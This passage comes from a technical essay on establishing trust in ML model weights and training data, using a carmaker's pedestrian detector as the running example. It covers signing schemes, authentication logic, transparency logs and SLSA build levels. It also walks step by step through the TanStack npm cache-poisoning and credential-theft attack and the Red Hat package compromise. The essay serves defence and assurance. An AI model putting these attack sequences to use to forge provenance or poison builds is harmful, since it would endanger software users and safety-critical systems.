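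A file can change after it is verified and before it is used. The carmaker may verify a file on Monday and load it on Friday. Kliukovkin describes a shorter gap on model servers, where a program checks the files once at start-up and leaves them on storage that other programs can reach. If only the main program restarts, it loads the stored files without a new check. Slow checks add to the problem because they tempt people to save a result and reuse it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that a saved result is no longer valid if the weights change afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying the model right before it moves from disk into memory.

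**A faulty verifier.** A program that compares digests and reports "no mismatches" will report the same if it compared nothing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) examines this problem in Hill's own verifier, which checks packages of evidence and the headline figures claimed from them. An outside engineer had shown that the verifier would accept a package with false figures, because the recalculation ran on empty input and found no discrepancy. Hill merged the engineer's fix and then found four more faults of the same general kind.

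Hill then measured how well his tests covered the verifier's rejection checks. The code could reject a package at 112 places. He removed these one at a time and reran all his tests, and for 75 of them every test still passed. The sixteen deliberately damaged packages he had made to prove that the verifier could reject a package detected only ten of the 112 removals.

Fixing the four known faults and testing those fixes raised coverage only from 37 of 112 places to 39 of 119. Writing tests for the individual refusals raised it to 112 of 119, and later to all of a larger total. Hill took these measurements himself on one small system, and says his measuring tools reported success seven times while measuring nothing. But he also cites a published flaw in cosign, a verifier in real use. The flaw meant cosign could accept an artifact with no attestation of the type the user had asked for, as long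 as it had a validly signed attestation of another type.

A few attempts to load altered weights are a good start for the carmaker, but each reason for refusal needs a test that triggers it. The verifier should also print how many files it compared, so that a person reading the log will notice if it compared only 12 of the 400,000 images the supplier delivered.

### Signing schemes in use, and the cost of checking

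The main signing scheme for machine learning is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which uses one signature over a list of digests. People usually use it through the Python package model-signing. As of May 2026, the latest version was 1.1.1, released in October 2025, which its developers label alpha software. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package hashes whole files or sections of files. It can't yet hash the individual arrays of numbers inside a model, so the digests no longer match if someone saves the same weights in another file format. The developers also plan to support signing the model's documentation in the same record. A supplier that signs through Sigstore can also watch the public log for signatures it didn't make.

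Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Adoption is weaker among those who run the models. According to Kliukovkin, operators still have to check signatures manually when a server downloads a model. He has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for serving models, and the design is under review.

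Slowness is one reason people skip the check or do it only once. In Dhekne's benchmark, verifying a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds. At that rate, the 400,000 images would take about twenty minutes if they averaged a megabyte each, which is acceptable for a delivery but awkward before every training run. Kliukovkin found that hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while reading it all again in a separate pass added up to 53%.

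Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run anyway. It hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so it catches any change made on disk before loading. Gan and Ghodsi report that this was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets than hashing on an ordinary processor. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA3, a newer family of hash functions. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times faster. Preparing a whole dataset for training, including loading and resizing, was up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model but probably more than a pedestrian detector needs.

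For an image, Sentry hashes the decoded pixel values rather than the compressed file, so the digest won't match the entry in an ordinary signed list. Gan and Ghodsi describe the label as a separate field beside the image and its digest. A carmaker using this method would have to protect the labels some other way, since changing "pedestrian" to "lamp post" doesn't change any pixels.

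## From a valid key to a party worth believing

The supplier's provenance statement contains the line "annotators per image: 3". The carmaker wants to use this in its argument that the labels are clean, because three people are less likely than one to miss a child behind a parked van. The carmaker's checks have shown that someone used a particular private key to sign a file containing that line, but not that three people looked at each image.

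Security researchers write the result of a signature check as "*K* says *s*", where *K* is a key and *s* is a statement. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a 1991 paper on how computers identify who is making a request, treat such facts as the raw material for every later conclusion. To get from "*K* says *s*" to *s* itself, the carmaker needs four premises about the party *A* behind the key:

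1. *K* speaks for *A*. This is false if a thief is using a copy of the key.
2. *A* meant to assert *s*. This is false if a script copied the line from last year's statement and nobody read it.
3. *A* is competent to know whether *s* is true. This is false if the supplier sent the labelling elsewhere and never saw who did it.
4. *A* is honest about *s*. This is false if the supplier dropped the third annotator to save money and left the line in.

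The signature verifies in all four of these bad cases.

### The derivation, and where it stops

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, treat who is speaking and who is trusted as separate questions. Their logic is meant to decide which requests a computer should grant, but what a speaker says can be a factual statement as well as a command.

Who is speaking depends on a relation called "speaks for", written *A* ⇒ *B*. If *A* speaks for *B*, then *B* counts as saying whatever *A* says:

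(*A* ⇒ *B*) ⊃ ((*A* says *s*) ⊃ (*B* says *s*))

Here ⊃ is the ordinary "if … then". A key can speak for a company in this sense. For trust, they define "*A* controls *s*" as shorthand for

(*A* says *s*) ⊃ *s*

Let *S* be the supplier, *C* the certificate authority, and *K*ₛ and *K*c their keys. Let *n* be the statement that three annotators looked at every image. The carmaker can then reason as follows.

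| Step | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *K*c ⇒ *C* | Premise: the carmaker got the authority's key from a source it trusts |
| 2 | *K*c says (*K*ₛ ⇒ *S*) | The signature on the certificate verifies |
| 3 | *C* says (*K*ₛ ⇒ *S*) | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | *C* controls (*K*ₛ ⇒ *S*) | Premise: the carmaker trusts the authority on which key is the supplier's |
| 5 | *K*ₛ ⇒ *S* | Steps 3 and 4 |
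| 6 | *K*ₛ says *n* | The signature on the provenance statement verifies |
| 7 | *S* says *n* | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | *S* controls *n* | Premise: the carmaker trusts the supplier on the number of annotators |
| 9 | *n* | Steps 7 and 8 |

Without step 8, the derivation stops at step 7, and the carmaker knows only that the supplier says three annotators looked at every image. Better cryptography doesn't help, because it contributes only steps 2 and 6.

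Step 8 combines competence and honesty, because the definition of "controls" requires only that *n* be true whenever the supplier says it. A confidence argument should treat them separately, since they need different evidence. Access to the labelling records is evidence of the supplier's competence, and whether the supplier saves money by using fewer annotators bears on its honesty.

The certificate authority must also be trusted, and Lampson and colleagues give it more trust than step 4 does. In their simplest system, the authority speaks for every party it names. They concede that this may look too strong, but an authority that can certify any key as the supplier's could certify one of its own and sign anything in the supplier's name. To deal with certificates that remain valid after a key is stolen, they accept a long-lived certificate from an offline authority only with a short-lived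 confirmation from an online agent. Someone who takes over the agent can at worst delay the certificate's cancellation.

### What the party meant

In this theory, Lampson and colleagues explain, "*A* says *s*" means that *A* is responsible for *s*, even though *A* may never have seen it. This suits companies, whose servers sign things with nobody watching. It also means that step 7 can hold even if nobody at the supplier ever considered how many annotators there were.

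Even a statement that somebody did consider needs interpreting. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed the messages computers exchange to establish each other's identity. A message is a string of bits, so someone has to translate it into a statement before any logic applies. Their rough rule is that a message can stand for *X* if the recipient may deduce that the sender must have believed *X* when sending it. Abadi and Tuttle warn in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (1991) that the result of an analysis depends on the translation.

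"Annotators per image: 3" fails that rule if the carmaker takes it to mean that three people labelled each image independently. One person may have drawn the boxes while two others skimmed the batch, or three may be an average. In either case, the supplier could believe its statement and the carmaker would still be wrong about the labels. An agreed definition of the field would prevent this misunderstanding. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, treat conformity with such a definition as separate from authenticity and integrity, and note that a record can conform even if the event it describes never happened.

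### Where honesty comes in

Burrows and colleagues go from a signed message to a belief using three rules. Here *P* is the recipient and *Q* is the sender.

- **Message meaning.** If *P* believes that *K* is *Q*'s public key, and sees *X* signed with the matching private key, then *P* believes that *Q* once said *X*.
- **Nonce verification.** If *P* also believes that *X* is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the present exchange, then *P* believes that *Q* believes *X*. (A nonce is a value made up for one exchange, to show that a message is new.)
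- **Jurisdiction.** If *P* also believes that *Q* controls *X*, then *P* believes *X*.

The second rule lets us infer what *Q* believes from what *Q* said, which works only if *Q* is honest. Burrows and colleagues restricted their logic to trustworthy parties. This was reasonable for finding mistakes in protocols, but a carmaker can't assume that its suppliers are honest just because it needs to reason about them.

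Abadi and Tuttle argued that the logic should not assume honesty, because some sensible protocols require a party to pass on messages it may not believe. They also found that honesty has no clear general definition, because the same behaviour can count as honest in one setting and dishonest in another. So they removed belief from the jurisdiction rule: if *Q* controls *X* and has recently said *X*, then *X* is true.

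Under the new rule, a liar can still cause trouble, but only through the premise that *Q* controls *X*. This helps a safety argument because somebody has to write that premise down for a named party and a named statement, and a reviewer can ask for the reasons for it.

Some statements can become false after they are signed. "We know of no serious labelling errors in this dataset" becomes false if the signer learns of one the next week, even if the dataset hasn't changed. The old signature will still verify, so the carmaker should ask for a new statement of this kind before each release. Statements about past events, such as "Three annotators looked at every image in the dataset with this digest", don't need renewing, because they stay true if they were true when signed.

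### Trust limited to a subject

Step 8 only requires the carmaker to trust the supplier about *n*, and leaves open whether to trust it about anything else. In the 1990 logic, for example, a server may have jurisdiction over which encryption keys are good without having jurisdiction over other matters.

Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, develop this into a logic for transactions that rely on signed evidence. Keys stand for authorisations, and attestation is a modality, an operator that qualifies a statement in the way "possibly" does. They write *K* ▷ *φ* for "*K* attests *φ*". From this alone, *φ* does not follow. It follows only if *K* has authority over *φ*, which they define as

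(*K* ▷ *φ*) ⇒ *φ*

(In this formula, ⇒ means "if … then".) Authority can cover a single kind of statement. One of their examples is a party trusted on every formula of linear arithmetic, and the trust doesn't extend beyond that language. A party *K* can also delegate authority over one predicate *p* to another party *L*:

*K* ▷ ((*L* ▷ *p*(*x*)) ⇒ *p*(*x*))

Suppose the supplier hired a labelling firm. The supplier can use this formula to attest that the firm has authority on how many annotators saw each image. But the supplier attests the whole formula, so the carmaker still needs a reason to accept the supplier's judgement of the firm.

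Delegation works especially well in Ruess and Shankar's main example, a consulate that issues visas, because if the state has authorised the consulate, its signed decision is what gives the traveller a visa. Similarly, when a file's owner asks a computer to delete the file, the request settles whether the computer should do so. But the supplier's signature can't make it true that three people looked at an image in March. For factual statements, authority has to rest on what the party could observe and whether it would report that accurately.

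This suggests limits like the following for the detector.

| Party | Believe it on | Do not believe it, on this basis, on |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | How many annotators saw each image | Whether the images suit the roads where the car will drive |
| Build service | Which commands ran, and on which files | Whether the code those commands ran is benign |
| Certificate authority | Which key belongs to the supplier | Whether the supplier is honest |
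| Supplier | Where its camera vans went | Whether those places resemble the carmaker's markets |

The labelling firm assigns the work, so it can count annotators, but it may not know where the carmaker sells cars. A build service runs whatever instructions it receives, so it can accurately record the building of a malicious program. The source profiles in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* apply the same restriction in software.

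If the carmaker trusts the supplier on everything, two contradictory signed statements from the supplier also let it prove that the detector is safe. This is because, in the calculus of Abadi and colleagues, a party says everything that follows from what it says, and everything follows from a contradiction. Trusting the supplier only on annotator counts rules out that direct proof, but in the calculus the supplier still says every possible count. The carmaker should therefore check a supplier's statements for contradictions before deriving anything from them.

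Writing down who has authority over what can expose bad rules, such as one in Ruess and Shankar's example. Hospital A holds the records of a patient, Peter, and will release them to his physician. It accepts any other hospital's statement about who treats whom. Hospital B attests that Alice is Peter's physician, so A needs to establish that B is a hospital, which its rule does by requiring statements from two parties other than A. In the worked derivation, one statement comes from hospital C and the other from B itself. Every step is valid, but Alice gets the records partly because B vouched for itself. The rule also needed to bar parties from vouching for themselves.

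Some statements may be credible only when two parties make them. Abadi and colleagues allow for this with a joint signature, which lets the carmaker trust the supplier and the labelling firm together on the annotator count without trusting either alone. The notation doesn't show whether one of them copied the number from the other. Cyberlogic can express the stricter requirement that each party attest from its own knowledge, but someone still has to find out whether each did.

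If the labelling firm itself signs a statement of how many annotators labelled each image, the carmaker needs to trust only the firm to count accurately. If the supplier instead writes "the labelling firm reports three annotators per image", the logic yields only that the supplier says the firm says so. Lampson and colleagues note that a party quoting another could be mistaken or lying, so the carmaker would also have to trust the supplier to quote the firm accurately.

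### Transparency logs

If the supplier gives its signed statement only to the carmaker, it can tell another customer something different. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a record of signed statements to which anyone can add, subject to the operator's rules, but from which nobody is supposed to remove anything. RFC 9943, by Birkholz and colleagues, sets out a general design, which works like this for the annotator statement:

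1. The supplier signs the statement, naming itself as issuer and the dataset as subject, and submits it to the log's operator.
2. The operator verifies the signature, and checks that the key traces back to a certificate authority or other source of identity that it accepts.
3. The operator applies its registration policy, which may set further conditions or admit everything that has passed so far.
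4. The operator adds the statement to the log and issues a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it.

Operators commonly build such a log as a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeating until one digest remains at the top. The RFC prints a receipt from a log with eight entries, which contains three digests, one for each level of the tree. The carmaker can work offline, combining them with the digest of its own entry to recompute the top digest and then checking the operator's signature on it. For a log of about a million entries, the carmaker would need only twenty digests.

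The log must be append-only, so the operator cannot change, delete or reorder entries. It must also show everyone the same sequence. If the supplier registers "three annotators" in March and "two annotators" in June for the same dataset, both statements stay in the log with their registration times, so the supplier can't later claim that it said two all along. The one exception in the design is that an operator whose signing key was compromised can roll the log back to an earlier point and start again with a new key. The carmaker should therefore keep its own copies of the statements and receipts.

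The supplier can still decide what to register. RFC 9943 notes that issuers may submit only some of their statements, and advises relying parties not to accept any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. Issuers also choose the identifier for each statement's subject, so a correction filed under another name for the same dataset could be hard to find.

The operator doesn't have to look at what a statement claims. The supplier may encrypt the content, or register only its digest if the text is large or sensitive. The RFC says that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", and that registration proves only that an issuer produced the statement. In the derivation above, the log gives lasting evidence for steps 6 and 7 but not for step 8.

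### When accountability gives a reason to believe

A log could still support step 8 indirectly. Birkholz and colleagues argue that reputable issuers have an incentive to review their statements carefully when others can examine them later. The strength of that incentive depends on what would happen to an issuer that lied.

Let *g* be what the supplier gains from a false statement, *r* the probability that someone outside reads it, *d* the probability that a reader discovers that it is false, and *L* what the supplier then loses. For a supplier that cares only about money, lying doesn't pay if

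*r* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Suppose the third annotator costs 5 cents per image. Skipping that annotator on 400,000 images saves the supplier €20,000. If discovery would cost the supplier €1 million, lying loses money on average once *r* × *d* exceeds 2%. A reader who checks half the entries and catches one in ten of the false statements among them brings *r* × *d* to 5%, which is above that threshold. The supplier's expected loss from lying is zero if nobody reads the log (*r* = 0) or if discovery carries no penalty (*L* = 0), so deterrence requires both.

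A log mostly affects *L*, because a supplier that can't deny its statement is easier to hold to its contract. It may raise *r* by making statements easy to find. It does much less for *d*. A reader needs the labelling records to discover that only two people looked at each image, and the supplier or its labelling firm has those records. Li and Xia describe a similar difficulty for a cloud provider that receives an order from a customer's AI agent. The provider can see the order, but the customer has the record of what its employee authorised. Accountability works better for statements that outsiders can test. If the supplier claims that it took certain images in Lyon, anybody who has the images can check the street signs.

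The word "auditor" can mislead here, because in RFC 9943 an auditor checks the log, for example by repeating the operator's registration checks and confirming that the sequence of entries is consistent. A log can pass such audits repeatedly without anyone checking the claims recorded in it, such as how many annotators there were.

Deterrence also has to affect the party that decides whether to lie. If a thief signs with the supplier's key, the supplier faces the consequences. A company about to close has little to lose. An honest supplier with poor records may check them more carefully if its statements are public, but it can't report facts that nobody wrote down. If a false statement is discovered only after a car has hit someone, the log will help establish who was responsible, but that is too late to support the safety argument.

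RFC 9943 leaves liability and loss of reputation to whoever applies the design. A carmaker that wants to cite accountability as a reason for step 8 therefore has to provide for them itself. Its contract could name the people who will read the supplier's entries, give them access to the labelling records, and set a penalty for false statements. The confidence argument could then cite the contract and the readers' reports, including any entries they challenged.

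## Whether a signed provenance statement is true

The carmaker can rely less on the supplier's honesty if a machine outside the supplier's control fills in the provenance statement. Suppose the supplier trains its detector on a hosted platform, a service that runs jobs for many customers. The platform can record which files the job read and which version of the training code it ran, and sign that record with its own key. It can't confirm "annotators per image: 3", because the labelling happened months earlier in another company's office. Lines in the same provenance statement can therefore differ greatly in reliability, depending on what the party that filled in each one could observe.

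### The SLSA build levels

SLSA grades software builds by how difficult it would be to falsify their provenance. Version 1.2 of its specification models a build as a job that a customer starts on a shared platform. The customer supplies some parameters, and the platform's control plane, which customers should not be able to alter, fetches the first inputs and sets up an environment for the job. The customer's own steps then run in that environment and can do almost anything, including fetch more inputs. SLSA is mainly for software, but it allows for any artifact, and a training run fits the model well enough, with the training script as the steps and the weights as the output.

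The specification defines three build levels above zero.

| Level | Requirement | Who could get a false statement past the carmaker's check |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The platform automatically generates provenance, which may be unsigned | If it is unsigned, anyone who can edit the file before it arrives |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates the provenance and signs it | Someone who controls code in the build or can affect the build from another job, and the platform's operator |
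| Build L3 | The platform also prevents jobs from influencing one another, and keeps its signing secrets away from the customer's steps | The platform's operator, or someone who finds a serious flaw in the platform |

Level 1 helps to catch mistakes, such as a release built from code that is missing from the main repository, but SLSA calls Level 1 provenance trivial to forge. A statement that someone at the supplier types by hand doesn't reach Level 1, even if it is signed, because the platform has to generate the provenance.

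At Level 2, the platform's signature prevents anyone from changing the provenance after the build. It also exposes anyone who uploads a package with a confusingly similar name, since they can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. However, the customer's build steps may still have access to the means of signing. SLSA says that forging Level 2 provenance takes an explicit attack, "though this may be easy to perform". The level is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired for evading a security control.

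Level 3 is meant to stop most attackers from forging provenance. It still requires some trust in the platform's operator, and an attacker could still break into the platform itself. In SLSA's example, the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attacker installed an implant on the build platform that added malicious behaviour to every build.

No level protects the carmaker from a supplier that deliberately makes a bad product. The supplier could knowingly train the detector on wrong labels on a Level 3 platform, and the provenance would still be correct.

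The carmaker also can't rely on the attestation itself to show which level it deserves. SLSA describes a security engineer who analyses a platform and then trusts its signing keys up to a certain level. The carmaker has to do that analysis or find someone else who has done it.

### Fields the platform observed and fields the user supplied

The values a customer passes to a build, called external parameters, can end up in the signed provenance. Suppose the supplier starts its training run with the parameter "consent: obtained from everyone pictured". An honest platform could record this parameter and sign the record. The record would be correct that the supplier entered those words, but the platform has no information about whether anyone pictured consented. In the notation of the previous section, the carmaker gets "the platform says the supplier says *s*".

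Some customer-supplied values are much better supported. If a customer identifies a version of the training code by its digest, and the platform fetches that version and checks the digest, the platform has verified the value. One way to distinguish such values from the rest is to ask whether a wrong value would have changed the job. A wrong code digest would make the fetch fail or bring in different code, whereas training would run the same with a wrong city.

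SLSA Level 3 requires the platform's control plane to generate or verify every field of the provenance. For the consent parameter, the platform can at most verify that the supplier entered that value. A carmaker that sees a well-known platform's signature could easily miss this and attribute the supplier's claim to the platform.

### True statements that leave things out

A provenance statement can mislead by omission even if every line in it is true. For example, it might list the supplier's 400,000 images as training inputs but leave out 30,000 more that the training script downloaded from the web. The carmaker could then search every listed image for planted samples without checking the web images, which are the most likely to contain them.

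SLSA does not prevent this. Under version 1.2, platforms need only make a best effort to list a build's dependencies, even at Level 3. The control plane generates the provenance, and it may have no record of what the customer's steps fetch after they start. An early draft had a Level 4 that required a complete list and hermetic builds, which use only declared inputs. In version 1.2, these requirements are only ideas for a possible future level.

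An incomplete list of inputs can support a claim that certain files were used, but not that no others were. Safety arguments often need the second kind of claim. The carmaker's test result, for example, depends on the supplier not having trained on the test images. Their absence from a best-effort list is weak evidence of that, even if the supplier is honest. In the replay of public pipelines described earlier, developers often failed to declare code that their own steps used. For stronger evidence, the carmaker could ask the supplier to train with no network access, using only storage whose contents the platform has hashed.

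SLSA gives each artifact its own level, regardless of the levels of its dependencies. If the supplier trains the detector on a Level 3 platform, the provenance can identify the pretrained network by digest, but the level applies only to the supplier's training run, and the network's author could have trained it on any data.

### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Their provenance was valid and named the right source. One of the affected packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to figures from the security company Socket in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

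TanStack published its packages with a release workflow, a file of instructions that the code-hosting service GitHub runs automatically. There was no stored npm password for anyone to steal. Instead, the workflow could obtain a short-lived credential showing which repository and workflow it belonged to, and npm accepted packages from whoever presented that credential. TanStack's own account of the attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reprints, gives this sequence:

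1. An outsider proposed a change to the project's code. An automated job ran the outsider's code before anybody had reviewed it.
2. The code put altered files into a cache that the project's jobs shared. The outsider then withdrew the visible change and closed the proposal, but the altered files stayed in the cache.
3. Almost eight hours later, the maintainers merged two unrelated changes, and each merge started the release workflow. Both runs loaded the altered files, which contained malware that took the credential from the build machine's memory.
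4. The malware used the credential to send packages straight to npm. The project's tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) notes that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow. The malware stole passwords and keys from machines that installed the packages, and used those credentials to infect other packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, by SLSA's count. One of the companies hit was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

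All 84 versions carried cryptographically valid attestations, and their main fields were correct. The trouble was what a reader would naturally infer from them.

| Field | What was true | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The run belonged to TanStack's repository | Everything in the package came from the project's own code |
| Workflow | The release workflow was running, on the main branch | The workflow's publishing step released the package |
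| Builder | The job ran on a GitHub-hosted machine | The package was the output of a normal build |

A carmaker that required the correct repository, workflow and builder would have accepted all of these packages. Inspecting their contents would have raised more suspicion. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared one package with its last clean version and found it was 3.7 times as large. It also contained a large file that the project's own settings should have excluded.

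Researchers outside the project reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. It says it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught this attack within minutes. Such an alert would not catch malware that let the tests pass.

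*After cyberattacks* (heise online) reports that TanStack has since switched off its caches and admitted it was careless, because GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow for years. GitHub (2026) has changed a default to block the most common form of the attack's first step, but says other forms remain possible.

### Was this a failure of Level 3?

Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, wrote on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". The trade press repeated the claim. If it were right, the strongest SLSA level would have failed against an attacker who combined methods others had already published.

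The SLSA project disputes this. It agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid, but says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent builds from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's secrets, or affecting the environment of later builds. The attack broke all three rules, so SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have stopped it.

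SLSA is right about the level, judging by version 1.2 of its specification. The specification requires a Level 3 platform to keep runs from influencing one another "even within the same project", and here one job influenced two later ones. TanStack had tried to create some separation itself by giving the job that ran outsiders' code read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't cover the cache. At Level 3, the platform must guarantee isolation so that it doesn't depend on each project getting its settings right.

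The claim that Level 3 would have stopped the attack is true by definition, because Level 3 rules out this kind of cache poisoning and any platform where the attack worked would therefore fall below it. The carmaker still needs to know whether a particular platform isolates its jobs. The attestation didn't show this, because the provenance that Kurmi prints identifies the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine and gives no level. If security reporters could mistake Level 2 for Level 3, a carmaker's reviewer could too.

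On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This leaves fewer places to attack, but everyone now has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

Kurmi's account also fits poorly with SLSA's description of the attestations as a record of what the build platform observed. Kurmi reports that the malware used the stolen credential to get a signing certificate and then wrote provenance for the packages it infected. If so, GitHub confirmed which repository and workflow the credential belonged to, and the attacker filled in the rest accurately so that the packages would be accepted. In that case, the arrangement may not fully meet even Level 2, which expects the platform to generate the provenance itself.

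The two sides disagree about the level, but they agree that provenance doesn't show whether a build was compromised. Kurmi writes that provenance confirms which pipeline produced an artifact, not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. SLSA acknowledges that a platform can accurately record what ran but can't establish whether the result was free of compromise. It writes of the TanStack packages that "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule applied to the resulting attestation can make up for it.

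So even a perfect Level 3 platform would leave a gap in the carmaker's argument. It could establish that a certain training script ran on certain files, but not whether the supplier meant to run that script, because it has no access to the supplier's intentions.

### The Red Hat packages

Another attack three weeks later showed why isolation is not enough. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious code editor add-on gave an attacker control of a GitHub account on 29 May. The attacker used the account to push unauthorised changes to Red Hat's repositories, and 32 malicious packages then appeared on npm. Red Hat found no product it had built or shipped with them, and closed the incident on 17 June.

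SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counted 64 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. The SANS Internet Storm Center explains that the provenance was valid because the attacker had put malicious workflows into the repositories and the pipeline really ran them.

TanStack's attacker used another job to interfere with a build, which SLSA Level 3 forbids. Red Hat's attacker changed the build instructions, and a Level 3 platform would still have carried them out. According to SLSA, isolation doesn't rule out malicious source code or build configuration.

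The security company Wiz says the attacker's changes to the Red Hat packages bypassed code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*. SafeDep traces the problem to npm, which checks the repository and the workflow file's name before allowing a package to be published, but doesn't check the branch. A rule that accepted only builds from the main branch might have rejected these packages, though it would have accepted TanStack's.

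SLSA 1.2 also has a Source Track, for attestations about how a change entered a repository, including who made it and whether it met the project's review requirements. If the project requires a second person's review, someone who takes over one employee's account would still need to get a change through it. These attestations have the same weakness as the others, because they can show that a second person approved a change but not how carefully that person read it.

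Malicious packages with valid provenance have kept appearing. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package in September.

### What a training platform can record

These attacks were on software packages, but a training platform's information is limited in the same way. Suppose the supplier trains the detector on a platform that meets Level 3. The platform could provide much stronger evidence for some of the following facts than for others.

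| Fact | How the platform gets it | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the images | It hashes the files as the job reads them | The job read these exact files |
| Version of the training code | It fetches the code by digest | The job started from this code |
| Duration and hardware | It uses its own clock and inventory | The job ran for 31 hours on eight processors |
| Digest of the weights | It hashes the output | This job produced this file |
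| Place of collection | The supplier enters it | The supplier entered "Lyon" |
| Consent | The supplier enters it | The supplier entered "obtained" |
| Care in labelling | The supplier enters it | The supplier entered "3 annotators" |

Even the first four rows don't prove that the job trained the weights on the listed files. A script can read all 400,000 images and then skip every night scene, so the list of files read may include files that had no influence on the weights. The carmaker would have to read the code to find out. A script could also run for 31 hours and then save weights that somebody had trained elsewhere and hidden among the inputs. SLSA's definitions allow for a build that does nothing to its input, so the provenance could correctly link the weights to the job even though the job did no training.

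A job's recorded duration can expose some lies. If the supplier says it trained the network from scratch on all the images but the platform recorded a four-minute job, something is wrong. A plausible duration is much weaker evidence that the supplier's statement is true, because a job can take 31 hours for many reasons.

Something like the TanStack attack could happen in training without any malware. Resizing 400,000 images takes time, so engineers often save the resized copies for later runs. Suppose an engineer tries an aggressive crop that cuts off people at the edge of the picture, and leaves the cropped copies in a shared cache. The next run could check the digests of the original images and then train on the cropped copies. Its provenance would name the right dataset and code, but the detector would have learned from pictures with people missing. To rule this out, the platform has to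 isolate the cache or hash the copies that the training script reads.

The equivalent of the Red Hat attack is a change to the training script. Someone using an engineer's account could add a line that relabels some pedestrians as lamp posts while the images load. The platform would correctly record the altered script's digest. The carmaker would learn of the change only if it compared that digest with the digest of the version the supplier's reviewers had approved.

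Many suppliers train on their own machines, which makes the level harder to judge. SLSA's guidance applies the requirements to every system that contributes information to the provenance. Suppose a hosted service starts the job and signs the provenance, but the supplier's server computes the image digests and sends them to the service. That server must then meet the requirements too. If the supplier's staff can log in to it as administrators, they can send any digests they like, and the hosted service will sign them.

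### Moving the point of observation

One platform may be able to record a fact directly that another can only copy from the supplier. For example, the software annotators use to draw boxes around pedestrians can record which accounts opened an image, when, and what each one drew. If the labelling firm runs this software on a service that signs its logs, the carmaker no longer has to rely entirely on the supplier's word for the claim "3 annotators".

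The logs would support a narrower claim than the carmaker wants. They could show that three accounts submitted boxes for an image, but one person might be using all three. They could also show that each account had the image open for four seconds, which may be enough for an empty road but not for a crowded crossing. The logs are still better evidence than a typed number, because a reviewer can check them for accounts that always submit identical boxes or never take longer than a second.

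A camera van can likewise record its position from satellites while it takes pictures. Someone could edit those positions before they are signed, so they should be signed in the van or soon after it returns. Consent is the hardest of these facts to observe. A camera can't record whether a person crossing the road has agreed to appear in a training set, and a signed consent form shows only that somebody signed it. Repeating the training run or using hardware attestation can strengthen the evidence about the run, but neither can show where the pictures were taken or whether the people in them consented.

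SLSA avoids part of this difficulty for software by trusting code over individuals, because people can analyse code. It traces provenance back only as far as something that a person wrote or reviewed. A reviewer who doubts a program's history can at least read the program. Inspecting a set of images is less helpful, because the carmaker can look at every picture and still not learn whether the people shown consented, or whether the supplier threw away the pictures that were hard to label.

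The carmaker should therefore ask the training platform, the labelling firm and the supplier for separate attestations, each covering only what its signer could observe.

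## Checking a provenance statement independently

The carmaker's separate attestations still rest on each signer's word. For one central claim, it may not have to take anyone's word. The supplier says that the delivered weights *w* came out of a particular training run:

*w* = *T*(*D*, *C*, *w*₀, *r*)

Here *T* is the training procedure, *D* the dataset, *C* the code and settings, *w*₀ the pretrained network and *r* the random seeds. An outsider can check this claim about a computation by repeating all or part of the computation, by having the computation run on hardware that signs a record of it, or by asking for a mathematical proof. With each method, the carmaker can trust the supplier less but must trust something else.

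### Rebuilding software

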